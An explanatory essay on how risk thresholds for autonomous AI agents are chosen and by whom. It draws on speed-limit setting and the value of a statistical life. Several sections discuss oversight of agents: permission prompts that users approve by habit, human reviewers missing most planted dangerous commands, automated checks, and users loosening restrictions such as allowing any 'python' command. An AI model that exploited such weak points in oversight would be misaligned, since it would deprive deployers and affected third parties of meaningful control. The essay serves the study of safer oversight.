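# How acceptable risk thresholds for autonomous AI agents should be chosen, and by whom

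## What a risk threshold is and why every AI agent has one

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must change or stop. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits of this kind for decades. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each action. An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them, so whoever deploys it has to accept some mistakes.

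Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, a training exercise for people building agents on Salesforce's business software, sets up an agent for account managers who handle merchants' support cases. The agent has three actions that change records: escalating a case, adding a comment and closing the case. Each action has a "Require user confirmation" switch, which the exercise tells builders to turn on. With the switch on, the agent restates the case and the intended change, then waits for approval. Suppose a company using this agent turns the switch off for closing cases because its staff are tired of clicking.

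Four parties have a stake in that decision. The developer built the underlying model. The deployer, here the company, puts the agent to work, and the users, here its account managers, give the agent tasks. Third parties are anyone else the agent's actions can harm, such as a merchant whose unresolved case drops out of the queue.

Other vendors offer much the same choice. Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation*, the documentation for a workplace AI product, describes a setting that lets scheduled agents update records with nobody watching. The setting covers a whole pack of actions, so an administrator who wants comments posted overnight may also be permitting closures unless he disables them separately. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes a choice between supervised and autonomous operation for each type of request, with the agent still pausing at steps where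 it has low confidence. Microsoft recommends its autonomous mode for trusted recurring tasks and for systems outside production. In all of these products, the administrator picks a mode without anyone having to write down an error rate.

The choice still results in an error rate. If the agent wrongly closes one case in 500 and the company leaves confirmation off, the company is accepting that rate, even if it has never measured it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same point about developers, who "necessarily accept some level of risk" whenever they release a model.

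An organisation's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is willing to accept, whether written down or implied by its settings. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as readiness to bear risk to achieve objectives, and its framework for managing AI risk does not prescribe a level. A setting is only partial evidence of tolerance, because it shows that the company accepts the current error rate but not how high that rate would have to rise before the company turned confirmation back on. A risk threshold specifies the error rate at which the company would do so, for example one wrong closure in 200.

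Requiring approval would not bring the rate to zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was considering as a replacement for the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have cared less than real users would because they were not working on their own code. Still, ordinary users of the agent approve 97% of the prompts they see, which does not suggest close reading.

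The risk a deployer accepts is the residual risk, which remains after all safeguards are in place. One definition of risk tolerance in NIST's glossary refers specifically to residual risk. Anthropic, for example, says its automated check "does not eliminate risk" and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Expected harm

To compare settings, a deployer needs a way of putting frequent small errors and rare large ones on one scale. The usual measure is expected harm:

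expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per unit of exposure × size of harm

Exposure is how much of the risky activity takes place, such as miles driven or tasks completed. If an agent makes 10,000 record updates a month, gets one in 2,000 wrong, and each error costs $40 to find and repair, the expected harm is 5 × $40, or $200 a month. If several kinds of harm are possible, the deployer calculates the expected harm from each and adds them up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same three quantities for AI-assisted cyberattacks: attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. It then sums the results over the routes of attack and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

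Exposure is easy to overlook because it can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More of the agent's actions therefore ran without a person approving them first. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

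Exposure and probability can also move in opposite directions. In the experiment with the swapped commands, the testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the automated check let through 116. If the commands that get through are equally harmful in both cases, an agent under the automated check would have to produce nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the expected harm to be equal. Anthropic says that business customers using the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. This is a crude measure of exposure, but the increase is far less than eightfold.

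The size of the harm depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring agents, scores how hard actions are to undo on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading a record scores 0, inserting a database entry that can be rolled back 0.20, deleting something with a way to restore it 0.70, sending an external message 0.80, and a permanent delete 1. These are defaults, which a deployer should change if its backups or approval steps affect what can be reversed. So the same mistake by the same model can do much more damage at one company than at another. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample.

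The same risk can look small or large depending on the unit used to measure it. An error rate of one in 2,000 updates means about a 1% chance of an error each year for a merchant whose record the agent updates 20 times a year, and about five errors a day for a company making 10,000 updates daily. Established industries include the unit in the limit. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation counts risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. They also show how a limit's meaning depends on its scope. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which looks looser but is about the same because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

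### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the risk of harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collect these examples, contrast risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do and serve as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk is a capability threshold. A model that can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets reaches it, however unlikely anyone is to use the model that way.

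Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A capability is dangerous only in combination with other factors, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets are defended, which capability thresholds leave out. Risk thresholds also let a company hold different dangers to the same standard, because it can measure each of them in deaths or dollars. And a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

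The practical argument for capability thresholds is that testers can evaluate what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe with little or no precedent. A limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

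Two years later, developers commonly followed the advice on capability thresholds but not the advice on risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models still mostly use capability thresholds, and that these are better at showing whether a harm is possible than how likely it is. A model can also cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale".

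The balance looks somewhat different for a deployer whose agent works in its customer records. The objection that risk is too hard to estimate is strongest for rare disasters. Wrong case closures are common enough to count, and a company that checks a sample of 10,000 monthly updates will soon have a usable error rate. Capability is also a worse stand-in for risk than usual, because a more capable agent will probably close fewer cases by mistake but can do more damage if an outsider takes control of it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one assessment method that accounts for this by treating competence and incompetence as separate sources of hazard. A risk threshold is therefore practical even now for an agent's everyday errors, but the difficulty that Koessler and colleagues describe remains for its rare and severe failures.

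### Size, acceptability and authority

Discussions of AI agents often treat three separate questions as one: how large a risk is, how much of it is acceptable, and who may decide.

The size of the risk is a matter of evidence, and for general-purpose agents the evidence is hard to get. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, which nobody can yet do for an advanced AI system working in an open-ended environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents that work across several organisations, reports that risk assessors inside companies will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, and those that do often have a much narrower set of permitted actions. Refusing may well be prudent, but the assessors have then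 decided whether the risk is acceptable without estimating it, and the agent might have been safer than the process it was meant to replace.

Testing can show that an agent's error rate is one in 500, but whether that rate is acceptable is a value judgement. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation chooses its criteria at the planning stage, then analyses the risk, then compares the two. The order matters because the people doing the analysis often want a particular result. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on reassessing agents after a change, warns that a deployer could pick a measure of loss or a safety margin that favours approval, and proposes that deployers declare both before they see any results.

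Some builders already state in advance how much error they will tolerate. Before running its experiments, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) set a standard that its permission system had to meet for use in companies. The standard included a precision of at least 0.90, averaged across types of permission, which allows roughly one wrong grant in ten. Because this tolerance is stated, a reader can disagree with it. But it limits only how often the system errs, so wrongly granting permission to read a file counts the same as wrongly granting permission to delete one.

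Who should decide is a separate question, because the company that gains from turning off confirmation is not the merchant whose case disappears. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate parties to set risk thresholds for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds in the meantime.

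### Why compare agents with roads

Road authorities have had to deal with all of this in public. They have long records of deaths and injuries, which they can compare with the distance people drive. Choosing a speed limit is an explicit trade, because faster traffic saves time but kills more people. Driving also endangers strangers, and a pedestrian gains nothing from a driver's quicker journey, much as the merchant gains little from the account manager's saved clicks. Koessler and colleagues report that some regulators in other industries considered the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving when deciding what to allow.

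Differences between roads and agents limit how much of any road rule carries over. A road's risk is well measured and changes slowly enough for last year's figures to be a fair guide to next year's. Agents change within months. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Road crashes are also largely independent of one another, while copies of an agent share their faults. Imagine 10,000 drivers who each have a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing on a given day. They will average one crash a day, and will have more than five on fewer than one day in a thousand. If 10,000 copies of an agent share a fault that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being triggered each day, they will also average one failure a day, but they will typically go thousands of days without any and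 then all fail on the same day. The expected-harm formula gives the same answer for both. Regulators in several industries deal with this problem by setting one limit for the risk to any individual and a separate one for single events that kill many people.

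## Setting limits from how people already drive

Most American road authorities start with the operating speed rule. Engineers measure free-flowing traffic and set the speed limit near the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. NCHRP's *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, a research report for US highway agencies, describes this as the country's most common method. Engineers who follow the rule treat ordinary driving as evidence of how much risk is acceptable. A company does much the same when it turns off an agent's approval prompts because its users approve nearly everything.

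### The rule step by step

Suppose a city is reviewing a street with a 30 mph limit. Engineers first record the speeds of free-flowing vehicles, meaning those that no queue, signal or slower car is holding back. A real survey would cover many more vehicles, but 20 invented readings, sorted from slowest to fastest, are enough to show the method:

27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 31, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 36, 37, 39, 41, 46

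The 85th-percentile speed is the 17th of the 20 readings, which is 37 mph. The engineers then round it to a multiple of five, either to the nearest, 35 mph, which six of the 20 drivers were exceeding, or up to 40 mph, which two were exceeding. If they leave the limit at 30 mph, 16 of the drivers are breaking it. Before posting the sign, the engineers may adjust the figure for a bad crash record, parked cars or people walking.

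The result depends on how many drivers are fast, but not on how fast they are. If the last driver had been doing 90 mph instead of 46, the 85th percentile would still be 37. It would also be 37 if the traffic had scared all pedestrians away from the street.

### Why engineers relied on drivers

The main argument for the rule is that most drivers judge speed sensibly. They want to arrive unhurt, and they can see the bends, driveways and parked cars that should slow them down. Another argument is ease of enforcement. NCHRP notes that a limit at the 85th percentile does not overburden the police and gives residents a valid indication of how fast traffic moves. If a limit is far below the speed people normally drive, most drivers ignore it, and officers have to choose which of them to stop.

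Engineers also thought that uniform speeds were safer. They were using the 85th percentile by the 1940s, but the best-known evidence came in 1964 from David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on rural highways with the speeds of other traffic on the same roads. Drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, and the rate rose for both slower and faster drivers. On this view, a limit that most drivers already respect is safer than a low one that only some obey, because it keeps speeds closer together.

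Later research undermined the slow half of the curve. Solomon's slow vehicles included cars that were turning or pulling out, which are at risk because of the manoeuvre. When a follow-up study in 1971 left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. Solomon also took the speeds of crashed vehicles from accident reports, which often relied on estimates. In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia, reconstructed speeds from physical evidence instead. They found no extra risk for slow drivers, while the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60 km/h. The extra risk for fast drivers is therefore still supported, but it is a reason to lower speeds rather than to match the limit to traffic. Solomon's data also came from rural highways, so they are weak evidence about streets where people walk.

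### How the rule hardened, and what changed in 2023

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD) is the US standard for road signs, signals and markings. In the 1970s it listed the 85th-percentile speed as one of several factors engineers should consider, along with the road's alignment, pedestrian activity and crash record. By the 2009 edition, it advised setting limits in speed zones within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, and several of the other factors had become optional. Some states wrote the percentile into their own rules or laws.

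NCHRP recounts that two organisations called for changes in 2017. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked the federal government to delete the 5 mph guidance and make the optional factors compulsory. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) wanted states to repeal rules that tied limits to the 85th percentile.

The 11th edition of the manual, published in December 2023, made part of this change. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), the federal government's guide to applying the manual, lists six factors for an engineering study: the roadway environment, the road's physical characteristics, its geographic context, its crash record, the speeds of free-flowing vehicles, and trends in those speeds. The 85th percentile is one statistic within the fifth factor. On main roads in cities and suburbs,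 the manual advises engineers not to use it without considering the other factors. The handbook also includes a chart of a person's risk of death when hit at different speeds, which can't be found by surveying drivers.

States had until January 18, 2026 to bring their own standards into line with the new edition. NACTO's *The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later* tracked adoption in the 31 states where NACTO has members. Ten adopted the new edition directly, 13 added a state supplement, and eight, including California and Texas, adopted a separate manual. These counts don't measure how many speed limits have changed. NACTO, which campaigns for reform, complains that there is no public record of which states comply. The next edition is due in December 2027.

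### Who is missing from the sample, and what happens next

A survey of vehicle speeds leaves out people on foot. A driver going 37 mph gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the danger. NCHRP lists this among the method's disadvantages, warning that drivers "may not be adequate judges of the externalities of their actions", meaning the harms to others. Even if every driver judged their own risk perfectly, the 85th percentile speed could still be too fast for everyone else.

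The rule can also influence its own evidence. Drivers usually speed up somewhat when a limit rises, as they did after the 1987 increase on rural interstates, so the 85th percentile is higher in the next survey. Suppose that each extra 1 mph on the sign adds 0.3 mph to the 85th-percentile speed on the invented street, where the limit is 30 and the 85th percentile is 37. If the city posts 37, ignoring rounding, the 85th percentile rises to 39.1. If the city then posts 39.1, it rises to about 39.7, and the process settles at 40. In general, the limit's total rise is the initial gap divided by one minus the drivers' response, here 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 mph. Speeds therefore level off unless drivers match every increase in full, but the limit ends up 3 mph above the speed that the first survey supposedly showed to be reasonable.

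Defenders of the rule reply that signs have little effect on speed. They argue that people drive fast on wide, straight streets, so a city that wants slower traffic should narrow them. In a federal study published in the 1990s, Martin Parker found that raising or lowering limits on ordinary roads changed speeds by less than 2 mph on average. Any feedback from posted limits to driving speeds would then be weak, and a low limit would mostly turn ordinary drivers into offenders. Defenders add that basing limits on measured speeds prevents towns from setting them artificially low to collect fines. The rule also leaves room for judgement, since engineers often post limits below the 85th percentile.

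Boston's experience supports part of this reply. In January 2017 the city lowered its default limit from 30 to 25 mph, and researchers compared 50 of its streets with 50 in Providence, Rhode Island, where the limit stayed the same. NCHRP reports that average speeds fell by only 0.3% and the 85th percentile did not change meaningfully, but the odds of a vehicle exceeding 35 mph fell by 29.3%. Those vehicles are the most likely to kill someone they hit, so the new limit probably made the streets safer, and an engineer looking only at the 85th percentile would have missed this.

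### Approval rates as an operating speed

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a speed survey is a record of how users respond when the agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the company was reporting 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives similar figures for the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Over one week, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single actions such as running a command), and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about one tool call in 220. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the prompts off from the start.

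Anthropic found that full auto-approval rises with experience, perhaps partly because some users take a while to change a default they never wanted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. While 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, only 34% did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruption rates therefore mostly measure how often users steer the agent, and are weak evidence of how many dangerous actions they stop.

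A deployer applying the operating speed rule would conclude from a 97% approval rate that users consider the agent's actions safe enough, and would stop asking for approval. Anthropic argued instead that such a high rate suggested review had become habitual, and it made its automated check the default. Kiro's new option also replaces many approval prompts with a model's review. An approval rate of 97% is therefore a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable, because it can justify removing prompts whether users are judging well or not judging at all.

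The enforcement argument applies better to AI agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how frequent prompts affected users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code it writes. A strict default may be less safe than a looser one if users routinely bypass it. This is a reason to ask users fewer and better questions, but it does not show that the actions they allow without checking are harmless.

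Changing a default also changes the evidence about how people behave, much as raising a speed limit does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists the automated check as the starting mode for terminal sessions. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, points out that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". If nearly all sessions run without manual approval a year from now, that will be weak evidence that users chose it. Usage figures from before and after the change also leave out the third parties whom an agent's actions affect. For example, an account manager can approve the closure of a merchant's case without the merchant seeing the prompt.

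### Judgement, habit or fatigue

An approval rate alone cannot show whether users are paying attention, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, and a user who never reads anything will approve 100%. To tell these users apart, researchers have to look at which requests people refuse and whether their scrutiny changes over time.

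Some evidence suggests that people use judgement when approving an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and still allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They also distinguished between the unrequested actions: 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. These participants were plainly reading the prompts. But the prompts described consequences in everyday language, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on the task on average, hardly long enough to tire of it.

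Developers can also be critical when they have something to assess. Vonk cites Anthropic's figure that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, although they approve nearly all of its individual actions. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output, for example with corrections, in 45.7%. Users who readily approve an agent's actions may still be demanding about the finished work. They can send back clumsy code, but rejecting the work afterward doesn't restore a deleted database.

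*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. The agents may have been writing better code, which the study did not measure directly. But a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Habit probably explains part of the rise. These reviewers still approved well under half of what they saw, so repetition alone does not produce a 97% approval rate.

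The main evidence for fatigue is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers caught fewer commands as a session went on. The later commands were no safer, so testers were paying less attention. But the initial miss rate matters more than the decline, because testers missed about five in six commands before fatigue had much time to build up.

Part of the explanation is that many prompts give users little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close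 review. But among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among developers in that survey who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions this way more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These results are a problem for setting limits from the behaviour of well-informed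 users, because those users were less careful than others in this sample.

Yan's study provides no evidence that people examine each request more closely when there are fewer of them. Another group of participants wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. When a prompt about an unrequested action appeared, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among those who were asked about everything. The comparison is imperfect, because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan recruited some of this group separately.

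On this evidence, approvals reflect judgement when the request is easy to understand and the consequences are visible, but much less so in the long streams of technical prompts that produce the 97% figures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers of permission systems to "avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences".

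A deployer can test whether people check an agent's requests carefully before approving them. The company with the customer-support agent could include some case closures it knows to be wrong among the requests its account managers see. If the managers refuse most of the wrong closures, their approval of the others is some evidence that the agent is working well. If they approve the wrong ones, the approval rate shows only that the prompts take up time, and the company will have to estimate the agent's error rate from reopened cases and merchants' complaints.

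## Pricing deaths against benefits

A city that bases its speed limits on how people drive never has to work out whether the time saved is worth the deaths. Economists make that comparison by converting both into dollars. According to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, the US Department of Transportation prepares an economic analysis for every rule it proposes or adopts, using standard values for deaths, injuries and travel time.

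### What the price refers to

The price of a death is known as the value of a statistical life (VSL). In USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), the department defines it as what people would pay for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. For one person, the formula is:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, their VSL is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million. If 10,000 people each paid that much, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die that year.

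The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members, without knowing whose. It does not measure the worth of a named person or what someone would pay to escape certain death. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in 1968, when he observed that people readily send money to save a particular sick child but resist a tax that would prevent deaths among strangers. Before economists adopted the VSL, officials priced a death at the victim's expected earnings, which valued a pensioner's life at almost nothing.

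### The official figures

USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect in March 2026, puts the current American figure at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, which USDOT took from nine studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. Economists dispute the reliability of this kind of evidence. Since 2012, USDOT has adjusted the figure only for inflation and growth in real earnings, so the increase doesn't reflect new evidence about how people value safety.

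USDOT applies one value to everyone, regardless of age, income or how they travel. Airline passengers are richer on average than bus passengers and would probably pay more for safety, but the department uses the same value for both. Britain's Department for Transport has in recent years valued a prevented death at between £2 million and £3 million, less than a third of the American figure. British officials rely mainly on surveys that asked people how they would trade money for safety, so part of the gap comes from method rather than from how much each population values its safety.

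Injuries are much more common than deaths, so USDOT prices them too, as fractions of the VSL. Researchers estimated the share of a person's remaining healthy life lost to a typical injury of each severity, and the department multiplies that share by the VSL. It counts someone with several injuries once, at the severity of the worst injury.

| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
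| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses these fractions. Its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) combines them with medical bills, lost work, traffic delays and property damage. It puts the cost of a fatal crash involving a large truck at about $15.2 million in 2023 dollars, and the cost of one causing only injuries at about $327,000.

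### How many hours a death is worth

With a price on deaths and a price on time, an analyst can test a higher speed limit. Leaving injuries aside for the moment, the limit passes if the value of the time it saves is greater than the value of the lives it costs. Rearranged, the rule is:

hours saved per extra death > VSL ÷ value of an hour

USDOT values an hour of travel as a percentage of hourly income. Its 2026 presentation for grant applicants, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, uses $21.80 per person-hour and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. At those values, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 628,000 hours of travel time, or 72 years. Someone killed at 40 might lose another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, in which case each hour of life lost is valued the same as nearly two hours of travel time.

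A hypothetical ten-mile stretch of highway carries 20,000 vehicles a day, with USDOT's average of 1.52 people in each. If a higher speed limit raises the average speed from 60 to 63 mph, each vehicle saves about 29 seconds, and all the travellers together save about 88,000 hours a year. That is 0.14 of the break-even figure, so the higher limit passes the test only if it causes less than one extra death every seven years. If ten serious injuries accompany each extra death, and each injury counts as 0.105 of a death, the injuries add slightly more than another death. The limit then passes only if it causes less than one extra death about every 15 years.

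The break-even is less precise than it looks. In 2016 USDOT told analysts to repeat their calculations with a VSL about 44% lower and one about 40% higher. The same adjustments today would put the break-even between about 353,000 and 877,000 hours. USDOT also says its values indicate where officials can be more or less confident that a decision will do more good than harm, rather than marking a line between justified and unjustified actions.

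Pricing deaths can justify spending money to prevent them, though people often object that it makes deaths easier to accept. USDOT's presentation evaluates a proposal to separate a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people have died in ten years and trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. The project would cost $50 million. It would save about $403,000 of travel time a year, too little to justify the expense, but preventing the deaths is valued at $9.59 million a year. Over ten years of operation, after discounting, the benefits come to about $57 million and the costs to $41 million.

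Discounting counts later benefits and costs for less than immediate ones, so the discount rate affects the price put on future deaths. At the 7% a year USDOT now uses, a death prevented in 2037 counts about 41% as much as one prevented in 2024. At the 3.1% that USDOT (2024) recommended before a change in federal policy, it would have counted 67% as much.

### Pricing the harm from an AI model

Anterola and colleagues apply this kind of pricing to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide this total among types of attacker. For each type, they estimate how much a model would increase the number of attacks and, in some cases, the chance of success. They then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers,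 lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model.

The last step is to compare the result with a benchmark. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion damage trigger in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and convert between deaths and dollars using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

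They warn that the inputs are illustrative. The $500 billion estimate for the cost of cybercrime has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the figures for each type of attacker so that the total would match the estimate. The release factors are their own assumptions. They are confident only that public access exceeds the benchmark, because it does so across the whole cost range.

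The benchmark is very strict, which makes that result less surprising. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would fail. SB 53's $1 billion figure also refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, 73% of which comes from common, low-value crime. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

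Unlike the road rule, the calculation also leaves out benefits. A highway engineer compares deaths with hours saved, but Anterola and colleagues compare harm with a fixed limit. They assume that AI gives defenders no help. To test this assumption, they calculate that $18.25 billion of harm would remain even if better defences cancelled all of the added low-value crime. They do not count the time and money that the model saves its ordinary users. Their method can therefore show that a release is dangerous by a chosen standard, but not that its harms outweigh its benefits.

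### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. At the current value of a statistical life (VSL), 50 deaths come to $710 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths. If legislators had meant the two thresholds to be equal, they would have been pricing a death at $20 million.

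The gap is much wider for injuries. Fifty injuries that USDOT would class as serious come to about $75 million, less than a thirteenth of the property trigger. The law's drafters probably chose round numbers to identify events that everyone would consider disasters, and didn't mean to equate a number of deaths or injuries with an amount of property damage. But anyone who uses one of these numbers as a limit on expected harm will get a different result depending on which one they choose. If Anterola and colleagues had used $710 million instead of $1 billion, the permitted level of access would have fallen from about 1.5% to 1%.

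### Harms without a price

Most mistakes by AI agents don't kill or injure anyone. Some have an obvious cost, such as the staff time needed to restore a deleted file, but the cost of others, such as exposing someone's medical history, isn't obvious. Economists argue that the value of many things nobody sells can be inferred from people's choices. Based on studies of the routes people choose to walk, for example, USDOT values a 1 mph reduction in traffic speed at 10 cents for each mile a pedestrian walks beside the traffic.

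No comparable set of prices exists for the harm agents cause. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* scores actions from 0 to 1, the same range as the injury fractions, but its scores measure how hard an action is to undo rather than how much a person loses. A permanently deleted file scores 1 whether it held a shopping list or the only copy of a thesis, so a deployer would still have to decide what each loss was worth.

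Economists also argue that refusing to price a harm doesn't protect anyone from it, because an unpriced harm tends to drop out of the total. The federal treatment of carbon dioxide supports them. In 2024 USDOT valued the damage from a metric ton at $241. In May 2025, following an executive order, it stopped recommending any value. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, now lists the federal value as $0 beside the $48 in its own model. USDOT does ask applicants to describe effects they can't price, but a written description is easier to overlook than a number. The physical effect of a ton of carbon dioxide had not changed, so the example also shows that whoever sets the prices can change the result without new evidence.

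### Very large losses

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from what people will pay to avoid small risks. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as large. On the same assumption, they would pay $100,000 a year to avoid a one-in-100 risk, which is more than most people earn. USDOT accepts that a constant VSL doesn't work for risks of this size.

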